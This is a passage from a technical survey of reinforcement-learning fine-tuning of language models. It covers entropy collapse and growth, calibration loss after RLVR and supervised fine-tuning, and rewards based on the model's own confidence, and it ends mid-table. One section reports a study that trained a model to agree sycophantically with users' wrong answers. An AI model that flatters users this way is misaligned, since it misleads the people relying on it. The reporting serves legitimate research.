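In 100-step runs on the 2B model, grading over-length responses as failures raised entropy above 0.5 nats by step 17, and accuracy on held-out problems fell from 45.8 percent to zero by step 50. With the net advantage set to zero, entropy crossed the same level 17 or 18 steps later, and accuracy fell from 55.7 percent at step 25 to 23.0 percent at step 50. With the same rule and exact sampling, entropy never exceeded its initial value, and accuracy reached 68 to 71 percent.

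To test whether higher entropy alone causes further growth, the researchers flattened the starting model's probabilities, which raised its entropy from 0.30 to 0.40, and trained it with a net advantage of zero. Under truncated sampling, entropy passed 1.0 at about step 26, compared with about step 45 from the normal start. Under exact sampling, it fell back to 0.30. Higher entropy therefore led to further growth only when the sampler's and learner's probabilities differed.

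*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) describes a more general version of the loop. The sampler can also differ from the learner because it runs at lower numerical precision or uses an older copy of the weights. Each update then pulls the learner towards the sampler at positions that usually lead to right answers, and pushes it away at positions that usually lead to wrong ones. The program refreshes the sampler from the updated learner, so the error carries forward and the next update adds to it. If the sampler were slightly wrong but fixed, the learner would settle down.

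One common correction, the importance ratio, weights each token by the learner's probability divided by the sampler's. With the top two tokens, that ratio is 0.9 for both "mat" and "sofa", so it shrinks the unwanted push by a tenth but doesn't change its direction. In the 2B experiments, these ratios left 98 percent of the difference between masking and failing. Making the learner use the same restricted set of tokens as the sampler removed nearly all of it, and held-out accuracy reached 69.2 percent after 100 steps.

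The 9B experiments measured the cost in accuracy. Wang and colleagues took a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model that had already trained for 20 steps with truncated sampling and no correction, and trained it for ten more:

| Sampling and rule | Change in entropy (nats) | Held-out accuracy after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated, no correction | +0.215 | 75.3% |
| Truncated, net advantage set to zero | +0.016 | 83.5% |
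| Truncated, learner restricted to match | +0.035 | 84.2% |
| Exact | +0.007 | 84.0% |

The model started from 78.7 percent. The two corrections gained 8.2 and 8.8 points over the uncorrected run, and both gains were positive in all four repeats. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the gain may be recovery from damage in the first 20 steps. The ten-step success of the zero net advantage is also weak evidence about longer runs, given what happened to the 2B model.

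### Collapse of reward with rising entropy

In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) found the same combination of rising entropy and falling performance in other models. They trained Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B on mathematics and on questions about tables and text, with four updates per batch of rollouts. They counted a run as collapsed if the reward fell by more than half within 50 steps and stayed down for at least ten. In each model and dataset they tested, the collapse coincided with a sharp rise in entropy.

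They then summed the predicted first-order entropy change for each token. Before collapse, the running total followed measured entropy, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.95. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that rise over the same period will correlate. The filtering experiments are more informative because they intervene on the updates.

An upper filter removed every token update whose predicted entropy change, calculated without the learning rate, was above 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the setting. A two-sided filter also removed updates with a predicted change below −0.1. In the worked example, with an advantage of 1 and an upper limit of 0.2, the upper filter would remove an update rewarding "sofa" (+0.332) or "roof" (+0.321) and keep one rewarding "mat" (−0.141). The two-sided filter would remove all three.

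With the upper filter, training stayed stable for the length of the experiment in all four combinations of model and dataset. With the two-sided filter, it collapsed earlier than with no filter. For Gemma3-4B on one mathematics dataset, collapse began at about step 250 with the two-sided filter and about step 500 with no filter. Smaller or fewer updates do not seem to explain the upper filter's stability, since the two-sided filter removes more updates and did worse. The experiments used settings known to collapse, so they do not show how often rising entropy causes trouble in ordinary runs.

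Cui and colleagues treat falling entropy as the failure, while YSS and colleagues treat rising entropy as the failure. The accounts are compatible because they describe different training conditions and different kinds of damage. With exact sampling, few updates per batch and no intervention, the covariance rule usually pulls entropy down, and performance plateaus. Entropy is more likely to rise when training truncates sampling without correcting the learner for it and marks long responses as failures, or when it relaxes the clipping limit on rising probabilities, which lets rare tokens gain more probability.

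Making several updates per batch can worsen either a fall or a rise in entropy. Jin and colleagues found that going from one update to four lowered final entropy from 0.118 to 0.018 with the usual clipping limits. When they raised the upper limit, entropy rose instead, and more updates made it rise faster. With four updates it ended at 0.54 nats, but average mathematics accuracy was 44.0 percent, only a point below the low-entropy run. A warning threshold from one setup may therefore not work in another. A moderate, steady entropy of 0.5 can be harmless, but in the 2B runs with truncated sampling, accuracy collapsed shortly after entropy crossed that level.

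### How well the covariance rule predicts real runs

Cui and colleagues report that the covariance matched the measured entropy changes. Two later studies seem to disagree on whether it does. Jin and colleagues compared the covariance between log-probabilities and advantages with the entropy change at each training step and found generally small rank correlations. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, found that a covariance formula predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases, and that the predicted and measured sizes lay close to a straight line with a slope of 0.99.

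The two studies tested different parts of the argument:

| | Jin and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the formula | Advantages, standing in for the logit changes | The logit changes themselves, measured between checkpoints |
| Interval | One training step | Between adjacent saved checkpoints |
| Runs | Five training setups on one 7B model | 11 runs at two model sizes |
| Rollout sampling | Full distribution | Top-p of 0.95 |

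Yu and colleagues measured how the logits had changed and calculated the resulting change in entropy. This checks the mathematical step from logits to entropy, which has to hold when the changes are small. They found that it still holds over the longer intervals between checkpoints, with a median error of 12.7 percent. The accuracy of the sizes is better evidence than the correct sign in 42 of 44 cases, because a guess that entropy always falls could also do well if it fell in most of those cases.

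Jin and colleagues tested the whole chain, from advantages through the optimizer to logits and entropy. This test is harder, and more relevant to a developer who wants to predict entropy before an update. They suspect the optimizer, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps, whereas AdamW, the usual choice for language models, rescales each weight's step using past gradients. Random variation between individual steps may also hide a relationship that would appear over longer periods.

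Other experiments suggest that AdamW distorts the size of the effect more than its direction. Wang and colleagues used AdamW in most of their runs. Across 35 runs with 13 training rules, the entropy trend over 15 steps had a correlation of 0.97 with the drift calculated from the sampler mismatch. The response flattened when the drift was large, and a model from another family, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, responded in the predicted directions but only about an eighth as strongly. However, these results concern the effect of mismatched sampling on entropy, so they do not directly support the account based on the covariance between log-probabilities and advantages.

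*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) tests per-token predictions of entropy change by removing selected updates from training. Among rewarded responses, removing the updates for tokens whose score predicted a fall in entropy made entropy rise without limit. Removing the updates for tokens predicted to raise entropy made it fall steadily. Like the filters of YSS and colleagues, these results support the sign of the per-token prediction but don't require its size to be right.

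One result from Jin and colleagues does not fit the first-order rule. Entropy ended at 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with positive or zero advantages, and at 0.88 when they trained only on tokens with negative or zero advantages. They conclude that positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. But if "mat" is right in the worked example, rewarding only "mat" and penalizing only "sofa" and "roof" each lower entropy by 0.099η on average. With exact sampling and one small update per batch, both kinds of training should lower entropy. Their runs made four updates per batch with clipping, so later updates used rollouts from an older policy. This setup probably explains more of the contrast than the sign of the advantage alone.

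### Whether entropy tracks accuracy

Even a perfect prediction of entropy would not show whether the model was improving. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with many variants of GRPO, including some that hold entropy near a target. Final entropy varied by a factor of about 60, from 0.015 to 0.88, but every variant raised average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks from 20.4 percent to between 42.2 and 45.7 percent.

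That undercuts the idea that a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy. Cui and colleagues' curve describes runs without intervention, in which accuracy and entropy both change quickly at first and then level off. A close fit over time in such runs does not mean that raising entropy by some other method would move accuracy along the same curve. They also note that other models and training data have shown different patterns.

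Yu and colleagues compared six training objectives at two sizes of Qwen2.5. DAPO changes GRPO's clipping and sample selection, EP-GRPO adjusts advantages according to entropy, and GTPO limits the entropy growth that comes from penalizing confident responses. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks when the model always picks its most probable token. It also gives pass@64 on MATH500, the estimated share of that benchmark's problems that the model solves at least once in 64 attempts.

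| Objective | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 7B | Pass@64, 3B | Pass@64, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.0 | 19.5 | 92.8 | 94.8 |
| GRPO | 24.4 | 31.7 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| DAPO | 24.4 | 33.4 | 91.2 | 92.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 27.8 | 28.6 (before failure) | 93.2 | not reported |
| KL-Cov | 23.4 | 35.7 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| EP-GRPO | 22.8 | 31.0 | 93.2 | 94.8 |
| GTPO | 24.0 | 31.4 | 85.6 | 89.6 |

At 3B, Clip-Cov had the highest accuracy and one of the lowest final entropies. KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training but had the highest accuracy only at 7B. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in the run and still had ordinary accuracy. The 7B Clip-Cov run failed late in training. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share containing a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2 to 1.0 percent.

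Yu and colleagues conclude that the objectives' entropy does not predict their ranking by accuracy. But each result comes from a single seed, and several of the benchmarks are small. Clip-Cov leads GRPO by 3.3 points at 3B, and that entire lead comes from six competition problems out of the 100 in three of the benchmarks. The accuracy rankings are uncertain enough that the comparison could miss a modest link with entropy, but it does show that a model with almost no entropy need not perform badly.

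Average entropy also combines right and wrong responses. Yu and colleagues found higher entropy in wrong responses than in right ones for every model they displayed, and the difference was clear in 10 of 12 cases when they compared responses to the same questions. Suppose right responses have an entropy of 0.2 and wrong ones 0.4 (invented numbers). If the success rate rises from 50 to 75 percent and neither kind of response becomes more certain, the average still falls from 0.30 to 0.25 because fewer responses are wrong.

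The relationship between entropy and accuracy also changes with the task and the model. During mathematics training of the Qwen model, Jin and colleagues found a rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy of −0.89 on a coding benchmark and +0.63 on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation on IF-Eval was −0.83. A drop in entropy would therefore suggest falling IF-Eval accuracy in Qwen but rising accuracy in Llama. Low entropy also went with greater overconfidence, which average accuracy does not measure.

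Entropy may be more useful as a sign of how many different problems a model can solve over repeated attempts. GTPO, which had almost no entropy, scored 7.2 points lower on pass@64 than the untrained model at 3B and 5.2 points lower at 7B, though its single-attempt accuracy rose. On three mathematics benchmarks, entropy in Jin and colleagues' Qwen runs had almost no correlation with average accuracy but had correlations of 0.46 to 0.59 with pass@64. For Llama, the correlations with pass@64 were all negative, between −0.12 and −0.31, so the link may be specific to Qwen models.

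## How fine-tuning changes calibration

Training can improve a model's answers while making its confidence less reliable. Language models are usually fairly well calibrated after pretraining, when they learn to predict large amounts of text, but later training often makes their calibration worse. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 documented this effect for reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the reports for nine later releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

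### Measuring calibration

In a made-up example, a model answers ten questions and gets six right. It gives 0.9 confidence to five answers, four of which are right, and 0.3 to the other five, two of which are right.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Here the gaps are 0.9 − 0.8 and 0.4 − 0.3, so the ECE is 0.10.

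The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The four right answers at 0.9 confidence contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one 0.81. The two right answers at 0.3 contribute 0.49 each and the three wrong ones 0.09 each. The total for the ten answers is 2.10, so the score is 0.21. Lower is better for both measures.

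Ranking right answers above wrong ones is a separate ability. AUROC measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Of the 24 pairs in the example, the right answer has higher confidence in 12 and ties in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. Random ranking would give 0.50.

The same ten answers with other confidences show how the measures come apart:

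| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 and 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

Giving every answer a confidence of 0.6 brings the ECE to zero but makes the confidence useless for choosing between answers. The Brier score gets worse because it is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. In the last row, the model is badly overconfident, but its ranking is as good as before. A program that trains on the half of the answers with the highest confidence needs a good ranking. A program that trains on all answers above 0.8 also needs each confidence level to correspond to the same accuracy as when the developer chose that threshold.

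### Where the confidence comes from

A model's confidence can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured from token probabilities, agreement among samples or the model's own statement. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO. Afterwards, confidence from token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.75 over five benchmarks, while the model's stated confidence had 0.53, barely better than chance.

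The probability a model assigns to a whole response shrinks with the response's length. If each of 1,000 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00004. Programs often correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.99 here, but that is the probability of a typical token, not the chance that the answer is right. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes calibration at predicting the next token from calibration at answering questions, and a model can be well calibrated at one but not the other.

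Agreement between sampled responses doesn't depend on how they are worded. If six out of eight responses end in "12", that answer gets a confidence of 0.75, however they reached it. Measuring agreement requires extra sampling, while stated confidence takes little compute. Stated confidence is also all that users see, but it changes with the phrasing of the prompt.

### Why rewarding correctness can produce overconfidence

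Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence follows from the structure of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The argument runs as follows:

1. For a given prompt, the expected reward is the total probability of the correct responses. Confidence does not enter into it.
2. The best policy therefore gives wrong responses no probability. If two correct responses have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and a wrong one has 0.2, the expected reward is 0.8, and moving the 0.2 to either correct response raises it to 1.
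3. A policy that always gives the same correct response is among the best. Nothing in the reward discourages such a collapse.
4. A model's logits change smoothly with its input, so near-certainty on a training prompt carries over to similar prompts. Correctness can change abruptly, for instance when one digit in a problem changes, and the model is then both sure and wrong.

The argument assumes that training reaches the optimum with no entropy bonus or KL penalty. The main text also states that any optimal policy puts all its probability on one response, but the appendix shows that every distribution over correct responses earns the same reward. A split of 0.6 and 0.4 between the two correct responses would do equally well. Maximizing reward therefore allows collapse but doesn't require it, so something else must cause it. The covariance rule suggests one possible cause, since updates already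 lower entropy on the way to the optimum when the model's first choice is usually right.

High confidence is justified up to the third step, because a model that always solves the training problems should be confident in its answers to them. The overconfidence comes entirely from the fourth step, which Ma and colleagues argue is plausible but do not test directly.

Their experimental results are more mixed than the theory suggests. Over about 120 steps of GRPO, Qwen3-8B's average confidence on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Averaged over the five benchmarks, positive calibration error (PCE), which uses only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. But ordinary ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248 by the paper's reported average (the five GRPO scores it lists average 0.263), while accuracy rose from 49.0 to 60.4 percent.

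The rise in PCE is compatible with the fall in ECE. The printed formula for PCE divides by the total number of answers, so PCE could never exceed ECE. The reported PCE values do exceed ECE, so they probably average over only the overconfident bins. If so, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew in those bins, while the average gap over all answers shrank. On AIME24, accuracy rose by 15 points and confidence by only about 10. Ranking got slightly worse, with a lower AUROC on four of the five benchmarks.

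*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the loss of ranking. To first order, subtracting the group's average reward amounts to pairing every right response with every wrong one and increasing the gap between them, measured as the right response's average log-probability minus the wrong one's. The pressure to increase the gap is the same whether a pair is in the wrong order or already far apart. For example, two pairs with gaps of +5 and −1 total 4, so the objective scores them higher than two pairs with gaps of +1 each, even though one pair is in the wrong order.

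The proof shows that GRPO can improve its objective without improving the ranking. It doesn't show that the ranking must get worse, though in the experiments it did as accuracy rose. The proposed alternative, CAPO, gives the most weight to pairs that are in the wrong order or nearly so, and leaves out responses whose reward looks accidental. With a 7-billion-parameter model, CAPO reached an AUROC of about 0.79 on AIME 2025, against 0.54 for GRPO, with accuracy at least as high.

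### A loop inside the advantage

A different mechanism applies when the outcome itself is uncertain and the model answers with a probability. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) rewarded models with the logarithm of the probability they had given to the actual outcome. This is a proper scoring rule, so it should favour honest probabilities, but it no longer does once GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

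Suppose an event happens 80 percent of the time, and a group of three rollouts predicts 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. When the event happens, the rewards are close together, with a standard deviation of 0.10. When it doesn't, they are far apart, with a standard deviation of 0.45. Dividing by these numbers raises the frequent gain from having said 0.9 about tenfold, from 0.12 to 1.20, but the rare loss only about twofold, from 0.60 to 1.32:

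| Prediction | Average advantage without the division | Average advantage with the division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.002 | −0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.023 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | −0.021 | 0.70 |

The division changes the update from favouring the true probability to strongly favouring 0.9. Bereket and Leskovec found that the bias grows as the policy becomes more overconfident, so each update makes the next one more biased.

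On simulated data with known probabilities, GRPO ended with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.239, compared with 0.002 for the same algorithm without the division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. When Qwen3-4B learned to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Two other reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and RLOO, also stayed well calibrated, so whether reinforcement learning harms calibration depends on the algorithm. Accuracy was nearly the same throughout, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the difference.

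The result does not transfer directly to mathematics, where a problem has one right answer and the reward ignores stated probabilities. Wang, Lou and colleagues had removed the division from their GRPO runs, and the ranking still deteriorated, so the deterioration there must have at least one other cause.

### The conflict between accuracy and calibration

An obvious remedy is to add calibration to the reward. One method, RLCR, uses correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sets out. Ma and colleagues argue that such combinations work against themselves. Let R be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, let φ be the confidence in a response, and let l be a calibration loss that compares the model's average confidence, c, with its accuracy. They assume that the model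 is overconfident on average and that right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. The inner product of the two gradients, which is negative when they pull in opposing directions, is then

−(∂l/∂c) · Cov(R, φ).

For an overconfident model, the loss rises with c, so the derivative is positive. The covariance is positive by assumption, so the whole expression is negative. In other words, moving probability towards correct responses also moves it towards confident ones, but reducing the calibration loss requires lower confidence.

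The proof holds accuracy fixed when it computes the calibration gradient, but the effect on calibration can differ when accuracy changes. If a model assigns a confidence of 0.95 to its right responses and 0.85 to its wrong ones, then at 50 percent accuracy its average confidence is 0.90, which exceeds its accuracy by 0.40. If training moves probability to the right responses until accuracy is 60 percent, average confidence rises to 0.91, but the excess falls to 0.31 because accuracy rises more than confidence. The conflict is therefore real for a method that compares confidence with a fixed target, but greater accuracy need not make calibration worse. The fall in ECE during the GRPO run is consistent with this.

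The evidence for a trade-off in practice is also uneven. On AIME24, RLCR reduced PCE from 0.510 to 0.214, but its accuracy was 32.8 percent, compared with 40.0 percent for a GRPO model that also had to state its confidence. Over all five benchmarks, the gap was much smaller, with RLCR at 56.5 percent and the same GRPO model at 57.4 percent. GRPO scored 60.4 percent when it did not have to state its confidence, so asking for confidence seems to lower accuracy somewhat.

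Ma and colleagues' method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), trains accuracy and calibration on separate parts of the response. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence between 0 and 1. The advantage for the reasoning tokens depends only on correctness. The advantage for the confidence tokens depends only on how close the stated number is to a target, which is the average of that answer's result and the group's success rate.

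If six of eight rollouts are right, the success rate is 0.75, so the target confidence is (1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875 for a right answer and (0 + 0.75)/2 = 0.375 for a wrong one. For a rollout with a stated confidence of 0.9, the penalty is 0.025 if the answer is right and 0.525 if it is wrong. Including the success rate makes the target less noisy, while including the individual result trains the model to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

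| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, confidence from token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO with the success rate as the only target | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| DCPO with the individual result as the only target | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| DCPO without separate advantages | 57.3% | 0.258 |

The last row is the best evidence that the separation helps, because removing it while keeping the other ingredients worsened both accuracy and calibration. DCPO also reduced ECE in Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with little or no loss of accuracy relative to GRPO. The separation is incomplete because both kinds of token update the same weights.

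The reward penalizes the absolute distance from the target, which is not a proper scoring rule. Absolute error is minimized by the median, not the mean. In the example, a model that could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones would therefore do best to state a confidence of 0.875 every time, although it is right 75 percent of the time. Ma and colleagues' proof that separate training leads to honest confidence assumes a proper rule, so it does not cover this reward. Penalizing squared error instead would satisfy that assumption.

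### Changing entropy on purpose

If sharper distributions cause overconfidence, then changing entropy should change calibration. Jin and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by adding entropy to the training objective, multiplied by a coefficient of −0.001, 0, 0.001 or 0.002. A positive coefficient rewards high entropy and a negative one penalizes it. They then compared the average log-probability per token of right and wrong responses.

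Overconfidence and entropy collapse were both worst at a coefficient of −0.001 and lessened with each increase. Part of this result is nearly true by definition, because entropy is the average loss on the model's own tokens, so a model with lower entropy must give its own responses higher probabilities. The narrower gap between right and wrong responses, described earlier, is more informative because lower entropy does not necessarily produce it.

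The researchers set the coefficient, so this is better evidence of cause than a correlation within one run. It doesn't show how much entropy is enough, and the largest coefficient made entropy climb continuously late in training. Log-probabilities per token also do not give an expected calibration error (ECE).

An attempt to damage calibration through the reward had a much weaker effect. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B to agree with users even when they are wrong. The reward was +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it, with up to 0.5 extra for confident wording. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, expected calibration error was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 0.103 after the sycophancy training. The error after sycophancy training was not significantly different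 from that of the original model (p = 0.38) or the fine-tuned one (p = 0.41).

Despite its title, the study found no collapse, but it does not rule out an effect. The model was resistant to the training, and before training it had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. The test also measured confidence from the probabilities of the options A to D, whereas the extra reward acted on wording, so the test would have missed any change in how sure the model sounded.

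### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward to exploit, but it also changes how a model's confidence relates to the quality of its answers. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports tests on six models, three tasks (translation, reading comprehension and school mathematics) and 12 confidence scores, 216 combinations in all. The tests used the prediction-rejection ratio, which is computed by discarding answers, least confident first, and tracking the average quality of the rest. A ratio of 1 means the score does as well as discarding by true quality, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Because the ratio depends only on how the score ranks answers, it cannot detect confidence that is uniformly too high.

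The ratio got worse in 112 combinations, 43 of them significantly, and better in 104, 47 of them significantly. The researchers conclude that the direction of change is unpredictable. The near-even split may be partly an artefact, because the 12 scores include both token probability, which rises with confidence, and token entropy, which falls with it. For the model BART on reading comprehension, the ratio changed by +0.626 for probability and −0.638 for entropy. If the researchers had reversed the sign of entropy so that higher meant more confident, both changes would probably have counted as improvements.

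Average token probability on its own avoids this problem. Its ratio improved in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task and fell in five, four of which were in mathematics. The changes were often large in both directions, so a developer still has to measure again after fine-tuning, but the pattern looks less random than the headline figures do.

The study also followed individual test items from the first pass through the training data to the end. For Llama-3.1-8B on reading comprehension, confidence rose while quality fell on 51 percent of items, the reverse happened on 12 percent, and the two moved in the same direction on the remaining 37 percent. In an example from a separate set of questions, a model first answered correctly that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence score of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it answered that lightning never does, with a score of 0.70.

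During fine-tuning, BART's confidence on reading comprehension rose from one pass to the next without any gain in quality in 45.5 percent of cases. Confidence and quality rose together in only 9.5 percent. One reason may be that fine-tuning raises the probability of any text that resembles the training data, whether or not it is correct. In two of the three tasks, there was a small but statistically significant link between confidence and similarity to the training set.

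Scores based on agreement among samples seemed to drift towards underconfidence instead. But that analysis used variance as the score, and variance normally falls when samples agree more, so its direction may be reversed in the same way as entropy's.

### Thresholds and temperatures after training

A threshold that worked before training can stop separating right answers from wrong ones, even if every right answer still has higher confidence than every wrong one. In the earlier example of rising confidence, training raised average confidence in right answers from 0.70 to 0.93 and in wrong answers from 0.50 to 0.83. Suppose every answer has the average confidence for its kind. Before training, a threshold of 0.6 accepts all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. Afterwards it accepts everything, including the 30 percent that are wrong. If the program trains on the answers it accepts,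 it starts training the model on its own mistakes, while the rising acceptance rate looks like progress. A new threshold of 0.88 would restore the separation.

Temperature scaling is the standard way to correct a model's confidences. It divides every logit by a positive number τ before converting the logits to probabilities. For "mat", "sofa" and "roof", with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a τ of 2 gives 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, and a τ of 0.5 gives 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The most probable token stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change if the model always picks that token. To fit τ, a developer keeps the model's weights fixed and finds the value that gives the lowest loss on held-out questions with known answers. This use of temperature is different from the sampling setting that makes rollouts more or less varied.

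A fitted temperature τ is specific to one set of weights. Suppose a model chooses between two options whose logits differ by 2, so its confidence is 0.88, but it is right 73 percent of the time. Dividing the logits by a τ of 2 lowers its confidence to 0.73. Training then doubles the logit difference to 4 and raises accuracy to 80 percent. The old τ now gives a confidence of 0.88, which is 8 points too high, and the correct τ is about 2.9.

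*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a temperature fitted on one dataset often fails on another, so a program that moves from algebra to geometry may need a new temperature even if the model has barely changed. A change in the prompt format or in how the program measures confidence may also require refitting. The paper proposes adjusting the model during fine-tuning instead, by choosing loss settings that raise entropy on held-out inputs. Choosing these settings requires no labels, but the paper notes that too much entropy would make the model underconfident.

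Refitting can require few labelled examples. Sahoo used matrix scaling, a more flexible relative of temperature scaling, and fitted it separately for each of the three models on 200 labelled questions. On the other 800, ECE fell from 0.101 to 0.060 for the original model and from 0.107 to 0.042 for the sycophantic one. In RLVR, the checker already labels every rollout, so a program could refit as often as needed. It should use problems outside the training set, because at the same confidence level, a model may be right more often on problems it has trained on than on new ones.

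Rescaling confidences cannot recover a distinction they have lost. With two options, for example, applying a single temperature doesn't change how answers rank by confidence. Ma and colleagues instead used a small neural network to predict correctness from the trained model's token probabilities. On AIME24, this reduced PCE from 0.505 to 0.297, but ECE fell only from 0.370 to 0.363, and AUROC dropped from 0.736 to 0.642. They take this as a sign that RLVR had distorted the model's internal representations. However, the network's input was only the 20 highest log-probabilities at each position, so the missing information could still be present elsewhere in the model.

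## Using the model's own confidence as the reward

Some training programs use the model's confidence as the reward, with no outside check on the answers. A reward computed only from the model's outputs or probabilities is called an intrinsic reward. Reference answers are expensive, and they get harder to obtain as models approach expert level, so a reward that needs none would let developers train on many more problems. The method relies on confident answers being right more often than unsure ones, and training can weaken that link.

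### The main intrinsic rewards

*TTRL* (2025) rewards agreement among a model's own responses. For each problem, the program samples a group of responses and takes the most common final answer as the label. Each response with that answer gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The reasoning is that a model's mistakes tend to scatter over many answers, while correct solutions all end in the same one.

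The other main rewards use token probabilities. In the formulas below, T is the number of tokens in the response, pₜ is the model's distribution at position t, yₜ is the token it wrote there, and H is entropy. U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

| Reward | Formula | Methods that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the group's most common, otherwise 0 | TTRL |
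| Negative entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(pₜ) | RENT, EM-RL |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) Σ ln pₜ(yₜ) | EM-RL |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U‖pₜ) | Intuitor |
| Sequence probability | the product of all pₜ(yₜ) | RLSC |

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three possible next words after "The cat sat on the", the negative entropy is −0.80 and the self-certainty is 0.32 whichever word it writes, because both depend only on the distribution. The log-probability depends on the word, and is −0.36 for "mat" (0.7) and −2.30 for "roof" (0.1). A log-probability reward therefore favours likely words directly, whereas negative entropy and self-certainty favour words that lead to later positions where the model is certain.

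Entropy and self-certainty can also rank the same two distributions differently by confidence. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39 and a self-certainty of 0.93. Probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 have a higher entropy, 0.65, but a slightly higher self-certainty, 0.97. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it rises steeply when an unlikely token becomes even less likely.

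Response length also affects the reward. A response of 100 tokens at probability 0.99 each has a sequence probability of 0.37, while one of 20 tokens at 0.96 each has 0.44, so the shorter response gets a higher reward even though the model was less sure of each token. Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes this preference for short responses but can reward repetition. If the model pads the long response with 100 repetitive tokens at 0.999 each, the response's average log-probability rises from −0.010 to −0.006.

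### What the proposers of RENT and Intuitor found

In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six instruction-tuned models with RENT on five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 11.0 to 27.0 percent on AIME24. Because a model can gain points by learning to put its answer in the required format, they also trained each model with a reward for format alone. The format reward raised the Qwen model to only 15.6 percent on AIME24. RENT beat the format reward in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

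On four of the five benchmarks, RENT trained the models on the test problems, though without their answers. Only GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had separate training problems. On GSM8K, RENT beat the format reward by 10 points for Mistral-7B, but for the other five models the difference was between −0.7 and +1.0 points. Four of those five already scored above 85 percent before training, which left little room for improvement. Still, the evidence for gains on unseen problems is much weaker than the overall results suggest.

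Prabhudesai's team also compared rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where RENT averaged 57.7 percent over the five benchmarks, the majority vote 55.9, self-certainty 55.5 and random rewards 52.8. RENT's lead over the majority vote comes entirely from the 30 problems of AIME24. On the other four benchmarks, the two are practically tied, with RENT at 65.4 percent and the majority vote at 65.6.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, proposed Intuitor, which puts self-certainty in place of correctness in GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics and code:

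| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench (code) | CRUXEval-O (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
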